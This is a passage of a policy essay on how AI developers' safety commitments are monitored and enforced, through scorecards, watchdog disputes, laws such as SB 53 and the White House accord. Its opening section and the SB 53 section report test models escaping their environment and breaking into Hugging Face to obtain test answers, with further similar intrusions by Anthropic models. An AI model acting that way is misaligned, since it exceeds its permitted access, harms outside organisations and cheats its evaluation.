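Outsiders know least about how a company uses and guards its unreleased models. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own, according to *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on that summer's incidents. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

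The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed.

Guarding against such incidents is expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. A developer that quietly skipped such monitoring would save a lot of money and look the same from outside.

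Bad publicity can also make these breaches harder to see. *The Courtesy Regime* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic got bad press for owning up, while a lab whose models misbehaved in a British government test that July got none, because nobody had named it. (In October the UK institute described what appears to be the same test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.)

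Suppose a company discovers a breach that nobody else knows of, and that admitting it would cost $50 million in lost business, while getting caught hiding it would cost $200 million. A purely self-interested company will admit the breach only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is at least one in four. Peers who want to hear about breaches should therefore punish concealment much more harshly than an honest report. Otherwise, reputational sanctions will mainly discourage companies from checking their old test runs for breaches.

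Companies may also publish mainly the incidents that flatter them. Some critics suspected that OpenAI's account was partly an advertisement for its models' capabilities. A company would be much less tempted to announce an incident that involved plain negligence.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments shows how much one can learn from public documents alone. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

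The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13.3 percent. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven of the 16 companies got zero. (The paper gives 22.9 percent in one place, but 17 fits the company scores it lists.)

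The eleven companies may still have guarded their models, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, had promised any such evidence, and companies have a good reason to keep security details secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled its own score. A company therefore scores zero for guarding its weights well if it never mentions doing so, and gets full credit for publishing a good policy even if it ignores that policy.

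Some of the high scores are no more informative. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that produce either, so those companies had little chance of failing. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

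So the study measures disclosure more than conduct. It is still useful because at least one company met each security indicator, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for everyone else. Peer influence might explain some of this gap, since the Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members are also big companies that get a lot of public attention, and they may simply publish more.

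### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The dispute is unusually easy to follow because the rule and OpenAI's explanation are both public.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of capability thresholds, the risks they pose, and the safeguards they require. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition.

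According to the middle column, a model able to get around OpenAI's own controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's handling of every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In the system card, OpenAI admits that its monitoring of internal use only reviewed what the model had already done, and would not have been adequate for the formal report on such safeguards. It also calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did, but it also had no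 robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its internal experts had confirmed the test results. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their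 own safety commitments*, names two other commentators who agreed with Calvin.

The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's wording better. The framework lists what OpenAI has to do in the last column, which doesn't mention autonomy. Another table appears to require a misalignment report whenever a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity rule would largely repeat that requirement. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so the critics probably didn't invent their reading for this dispute.

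OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because there is less reason to guard against a model sabotaging its developer if it can't work for long on its own. But then it matters a lot whether this model could. The system card reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. This makes the model's lack of autonomy less obvious, though it isn't the same as an attack without human direction.

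### Did Deep Think need a new evaluation?

The Midas Project's dispute with Google is more about hidden facts than about wording. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher says Google's safety framework commits the company to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

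The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and found nothing to prevent a release. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days the public used a frontier model while Google pointed to the evaluation of an older one.

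The inference is plausible, but only Google can confirm it. The benchmark result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score much higher without any change to the underlying model. A fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think, but Gallagher doesn't give one. Still, "material increase in performance" covers an increase from any source, and more than doubling a score seems material.

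The words Gallagher quotes also promise an evaluation but don't mention publishing it. If Google ran more tests, as it says, it may have kept that promise. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those tests were thorough or took place before the launch. The Midas Project can fairly say that Google should have published the results, but that is a complaint about what the norm should be.

### Agreeing that someone broke the rule

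Stand-up comedians keep their rules about who owns a joke simple so that a bystander can apply them. Safety frameworks are much harder to apply, which weakens punishment even if everyone means well.

Suppose a sanction will only hurt a developer if three large customers all act on it. If the rule is clear enough for each customer to have a 90 percent chance of recognising a breach, all three will recognise it 73 percent of the time. If the wording splits readers evenly, each has a 50 percent chance, and all three will agree only 12.5 percent of the time. In the earlier example with a patient dog walker, the norm collapsed once the chance of punishment fell below about 46 percent. (The calculation assumes that the customers decide independently. They might talk to one another and reach the same conclusion, but it could as easily be the wrong one.)

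Even careful readers disagree about AI companies' promises. Two of the researchers on the White House study separately scored every company on the same indicators and agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, compared with about half if they had guessed. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments and to how much detail each company published. They resolved their differences by discussion, which an accused company's customers, rivals and employees can't easily do.

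Even when a norm sets a numerical limit, a breach can still be hard to judge if the developer decides which models the limit covers. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 banned the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent.

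OpenAI's next dispute was about when a model had crossed a threshold. After the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It first designated a model as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI responded, but it chose the date, and until then its critics could only argue about definitions.

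### Who judges now

Scorecards are the easiest form of outside judgement to produce, since they rely mostly on published documents. The Future of Life Institute's grades are the best known. Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety frameworks, and scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

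Scorecard graders can spot a missing document or a weakened promise within days, but they are much less likely to spot a false promise because they don't see what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues warn that a framework may not reflect what its developer does in practice.

Government institutes come closer to being able to see and judge a breach. CAISI and the UK institute both tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that CAISI has added early-access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the institutes mainly test what a model can do and how easily people can get around its safeguards. They don't usually announce whether a company has kept its word, and they might lose their access if they did, because companies grant it voluntarily.

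METR sometimes sees more than either, and comes closest to giving a verdict. Anthropic had published a report claiming that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. METR based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

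Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR saw these examples and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or rival who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. Someone who also read METR's review would know that an informed outsider was worried, but wouldn't know exactly what METR had seen.

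METR's review is better than nothing, and METR clearly didn't feel obliged to flatter the company that had let it in. But the review falls far short of the nuclear industry's system, in which engineers from other plants inspect every site and every chief executive hears every grade. It also required the company's consent, which a developer with more to hide can refuse.

### What the laws add

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. This made the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex a legal one, at least in principle. In February the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

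SB 53 enforces whatever framework a company chooses to write. Johnston complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets" is, because a developer only has to adopt a plan, be honest about it, and change it when necessary. Gallagher says that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law, which means the law does not cover the detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the law makes some breaches easier to punish but gives companies a reason to promise less.

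Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of both thresholds. Another category covers models that deliberately evade their developer's controls, but *The Courtesy Regime* argues that it didn't apply because OpenAI itself had switched off the relevant controls. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it that August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

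In September the Midas Project made a second accusation under the same law. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on the danger of losing control of them, and had not done so (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published.

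California's attorney general has since opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in August, and subpoenaed OpenAI, in September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI's peers might learn more from this case than from any scorecard, because a lawsuit can make internal documents public. A ruling could take years, but it would also give them a public verdict to act on, much like the judgments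 that the diamond dealers posted in their club rooms.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up close to California's law. CSIS explains that lawmakers removed a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, so developers only have to disclose whether they used any. They also removed protections for whistleblowers, which California kept. Developers have to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory.

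The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to get an outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Both exceptions are open to dispute, particularly over what counts as similar.

The code defines a serious incident more broadly than the American laws do. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harm to people, property or the environment. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify as a cybersecurity breach, but according to *The Courtesy Regime*, the European rules came into force about two weeks too late to cover that one.

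All of these reports go to the authorities. Rivals, customers and job applicants learn nothing from them unless someone publishes them, so the laws may do more to inform officials than to inform the people who could impose a reputational sanction.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

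1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. The company also makes sure that its models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

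This covers what outsiders find hardest to see, including what happens during training. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually make the rules clearer.

But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but didn't say who might be on it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

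| | Status | Outside evaluation | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer discloses whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Developer discloses whether it used any | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Required, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
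| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Promised by all six companies | Not among the four layers |

The accord's weakness as a basis for peer pressure is that the auditors report to each company's own board. Rivals could soon find out if a signatory had never hired an outside auditor, and could fairly criticise it for that. They would be much less likely to find out if an auditor had discovered a serious problem and the board had decided not to fix it.

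## What followed when developers broke or weakened commitments

Frontier developers have already broken or weakened several public promises. The clearest objection from their peers came in July 2025, when researchers at two rival companies criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by name.

### xAI and the missing system card

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised to disclose what its models could do and to be open about how it assessed their risks. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, and it had published no safety tests for earlier versions either, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The company was already getting bad press that month because an older version of Grok had praised Hitler.

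Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless" and a break with other major developers' practices. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the affair "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he works for a competitor, "but it's not about competition."

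He was right to expect suspicion, but the criticism is harder to dismiss as salesmanship because both men also credited other rivals. Barak listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek among the companies that publish such reports. Marks said Google and OpenAI had problems too, but at least did some testing before release and wrote up the results.

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions. The company seems to have faced only criticism. Marks and Barak were posting as individuals, and neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai mentions a customer, supplier or rival company that stopped dealing with xAI.

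In August, xAI published a safety framework and a model card for Grok 4. The card suggests that the missing information had mattered, because xAI rated the model's biology and chemistry skills as strong, so its safety depended on refusals and filters. Yet Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published about two weeks after the framework. A week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied with a request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It stopped complying within about another week.

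xAI soon broke a rule of its own. The coding model it released a week after publishing its framework scored 71.9 percent on MASK, well over the framework's 50 percent limit on lying. MASK tests whether models mislead people under pressure. In one question, a model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers ask the same question again without the pressure, and count it as a lie if the answers conflict. Gallagher recorded the breach for the Midas Project and mentions no objection from a rival.

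xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, is a clear improvement on having no card. xAI gave outside testers an early version of the model, and measured a dishonesty rate of 27 percent on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4. It also published some unflattering results. When an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32 percent of test scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate. But the public could already use the model in xAI's apps when the company wrote the card.

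It is hard to say how much of this xAI did because of its peers. The framework appeared about a month after Marks and Barak complained, so they may have embarrassed the company into publishing it. But xAI had met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 with only a draft, made up largely of placeholders, and had already promised an updated version within three months. Governments were also starting to require such documents, and California's Senate Bill 53 was in force by the time of the Grok 4.20 card. The criticism may have led xAI to publish the framework sooner in August, but it probably had little to do with the card in April.

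It also did little to improve the framework. The February draft included thresholds for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the final version left them out.

### Google's late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on its most powerful new models, but it argued that this release was only experimental. Outside commentators complained about the delay and the card's lack of detail. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise.

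Peers added little to this pressure. Marks brought up Google's and OpenAI's problems mainly to show that xAI's were worse, and OpenAI was in a poor position to complain because it had also released models before publishing their system cards.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card in February 2026, but only a week after its dispute with the Midas Project over Deep Think began. Late publication is one of the easier faults to correct, since Google only had to publish sooner what it already planned to publish.

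### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a far more expensive promise in July 2023, when it set up its superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over the four years.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders resigned and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

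Outsiders could hardly have noticed this at the time, because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it owned or how it would count the team's share. The promise ran until 2027, so the company could also have said that it would catch up later. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company starts with 100 units and doubles its supply every year, it will have 1,600 units after four years, and the promised 20 will be 1.25 percent of the total.

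OpenAI got bad publicity and lost researchers, but by the time the broken commitment was reported, the team that had been promised the computing power no longer existed. Public criticism in 2023 might have helped, but the people who knew enough to make it worked for OpenAI.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise of any developer. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing training or delaying a release if its models became too capable for its existing safety procedures. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

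Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he gives several reasons for it.

One explanation is that Anthropic couldn't have met its own requirements in time. People generally understood the next levels of the old policy to require protection against theft by governments. Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the think tank RAND, which judged the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

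Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone would have achieved little, because some companies close behind the leaders would have treated it as a chance to overtake. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*).

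Karnofsky's most interesting reason is that the commitment put pressure on Anthropic's own judgement. The company decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and crossing one of the higher ones would have triggered a ruinous pause. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. When a company judges itself, a larger penalty (L) can lower the chance of detection (p) and may therefore weaken the norm, whereas in the deterrence formula a larger penalty always strengthens it.

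The evidence was ambiguous, which left plenty of room for such pressure. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

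Karnofsky writes that the old policy was always supposed to work through embarrassment, because a company will try hard not to miss a standard it has publicly linked to safety. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required work from many departments with other priorities, and a public promise got them to cooperate. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, and he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Still, his account is direct testimony that reputation can change what a developer does, at least when the target is achievable.

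Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back but no one wants to go first. Karnofsky, who works there, doubts that the race is a coordination problem, because some companies would rather win it than have everyone slow down. If he is right, those companies won't join in punishing a developer that breaks its promise to pause.

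### The critics' case

Few critics argued that Anthropic should have kept the old policy whatever happened. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he still wanted people to hold the company to account, because it had encouraged them to rely on the promise.

He had good evidence for this. Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reprints an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger also saw a substantial chance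 that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 traders put the chance at about zero.

The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, and it had an escape clause in case rivals were careless. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had made a binding commitment. Hubinger said after the change that he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He recalled that many people had earlier understood from Anthropic employees that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

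Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but he thought the change would make other developers less willing to accept sacrifices for safety. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. He meant that without a fixed limit, a company can justify accepting one small danger after another.

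Williams and Freund suspect that the change weakened reputational pressure. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach that attracted a lot of attention and perhaps government intervention. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund doubt that people would react as strongly if Anthropic concluded in one of these reports that the risk was unacceptably high and released the model anyway. They still came to view the new policy more favourably, largely because no other developer explains such decisions so systematically.

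Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would "easily" discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so some of the groups best placed to punish a developer would punish it for keeping its commitments.

### Did anyone punish Anthropic?

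Customers apparently didn't leave Anthropic over the change to its commitments. Gallagher wrote a few weeks later that the company's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year. Some customers may have left without saying why, but not enough to make a visible difference.

That same week, one large customer was threatening to leave because it wanted fewer safeguards. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic until Friday to loosen its limits on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to give way on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the dispute was unrelated to the new policy.

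The dispute makes it much harder to measure what the change did to Anthropic's reputation. AI researchers were praising the company for standing up to the Pentagon while others accused it of breaking its word. A job applicant may have admired the refusal more than they disliked the new policy. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have given figures showing whether recruiting became harder.

Rival developers had little reason to complain when Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. The critics Mowshowitz quotes mostly came from AI-risk organisations and forums, and none spoke for another developer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed much the same doubts as Anthropic about one company slowing down alone, so he was poorly placed to condemn Anthropic for acting on them.

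Anthropic responded to some criticism. In April, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. None of the updates it listed up to the end of May restored the commitment to pause.

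### Revising a promise and breaking it

Anthropic changed its rule before any of its models had clearly broken it, and it published its reasons. xAI broke a limit it had set a week earlier. OpenAI formally kept its promise of computing power but reportedly refused to provide it. Openly revising a commitment does less damage than what xAI or OpenAI did, because rivals, customers and governments know what the company is now committed to and can prepare. Karnofsky adds that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal, by suggesting that companies drop their commitments as soon as those commitments constrain them.

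He goes further and asks people to judge such changes on their merits, without presuming that weakening a promise is bad in itself. This would give companies an incentive to make promises they don't intend to keep. Suppose a promise to pause earns a developer goodwill worth $40 million a year, mainly by making it easier to hire, and the developer drops the promise after two and a half years. If people then treat it like any company that never made the promise, it loses the $40 million a year but keeps the $100 million it has already gained, even if it never meant to pause. To cancel that gain, people would have to treat it worse than a company that had never promised anything, until it had lost another $100 million.

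A penalty for openly revising a commitment is unfair to a developer that made it sincerely and later learned better, and outsiders can't easily tell which developers were sincere. It could also make companies promise less in the first place. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable. The penalty for an open revision should therefore be lighter than for a hidden breach, but it can't be zero.

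### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to information sharing. They used public evidence up to June 3 and a survey the institute sent to the companies. Each expert gave letter grades, and the institute averaged them.

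| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

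The reviewers described the retreat from pausing by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving goalposts". Some of them had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals the year before, so Anthropic can't have started the whole retreat.

The Future of Life Institute tells Anthropic to reverse the February change and "restore credibility of commitments". But the change didn't lower Anthropic's overall grade, and the company still came first, with the best mark for its safety framework. The overall grade is an average over six areas, so a serious lapse in one may not affect it much, and a customer who looked only at the ranking wouldn't have learned about the broken promise. The other leading developers had also weakened their pledges, so none could overtake Anthropic by having kept one.

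xAI had the opposite experience. It had published a framework and several model cards, yet it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the results of xAI's tests to its decisions about release. They evidently wanted more than documents.

Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, gave dire warnings at a United Nations conference around the time the report came out. A company that wants to ignore a bad grade can easily blame the graders, though their views don't make the grade wrong. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

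Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Outsiders can test open models freely, but customers can also remove the controls, which is part of what worries the reviewers.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said five of the nine had completed it, though there was almost no interest at first, and took this as a sign that they care.

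The companies probably do care somewhat about the Index, but Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, and answering a survey takes little effort. The five that answered also took the top five places. This may be partly because the survey let them supply favourable evidence, but it also suggests that the Index reaches companies that were already trying. All four developers that weakened their pledges to pause were among the five, so the Index didn't prevent them from doing so, whatever effect it had on their internal discussions.

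### Which norms recovered

| Commitment | What happened | Who objected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card (xAI) | None for Grok 4 at launch | Researchers at two rivals, the press | A card in August 2025, and others since |
| Publish a system card (Google) | About three weeks late | Commentators, British parliamentarians | A separate card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Keep a model's dishonesty below 50 percent (xAI) | Coding model scored 71.9 percent | The Midas Project | Grok 4.20 scored 27 percent, on a modified test |
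| Give a safety team computing power (OpenAI) | Reportedly never delivered | The press, former staff | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Pause if safeguards fall short (Anthropic and three others) | Weakened or dropped | Commentators, the Index's reviewers | More reporting by Anthropic, but no return to the old pledge |

The norm of publishing a system card recovered best. The dishonesty limit is harder to judge because xAI's later general models met it, but the company never accepted that it had broken the rule and could still exempt its next coding model. The more demanding promises, to hand over computing power or to stop, did not recover.

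The cases also differ in how many other developers were still following the norm. When xAI published no system card, most other major developers were still publishing theirs, so Marks could present xAI as the exception. By July 2026, the four leading American developers other than xAI had all backed away from pausing, so none could accuse another without inviting the same charge. The Future of Life Institute found that the same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

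Legislators also did more to support system cards and frameworks than pausing. They made frameworks compulsory in several places, but Karnofsky saw no law that came close to requiring a developer to pause. He thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, a norm that developers abandon early may also lose its chance of becoming law.

Karnofsky used to expect good practice to spread through companies competing over the wording of their policies. He now thinks it spreads when committed employees at a few companies do something well and the other companies come under pressure to match whatever outsiders can see of it. This account fits these cases fairly well, and it implies that peer pressure will do least for safeguards that outsiders can't see.

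Developers may still hold back a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Index appeared. But a company is harder to shame for continuing if it has withdrawn its promise to stop.

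## Researchers who can leave

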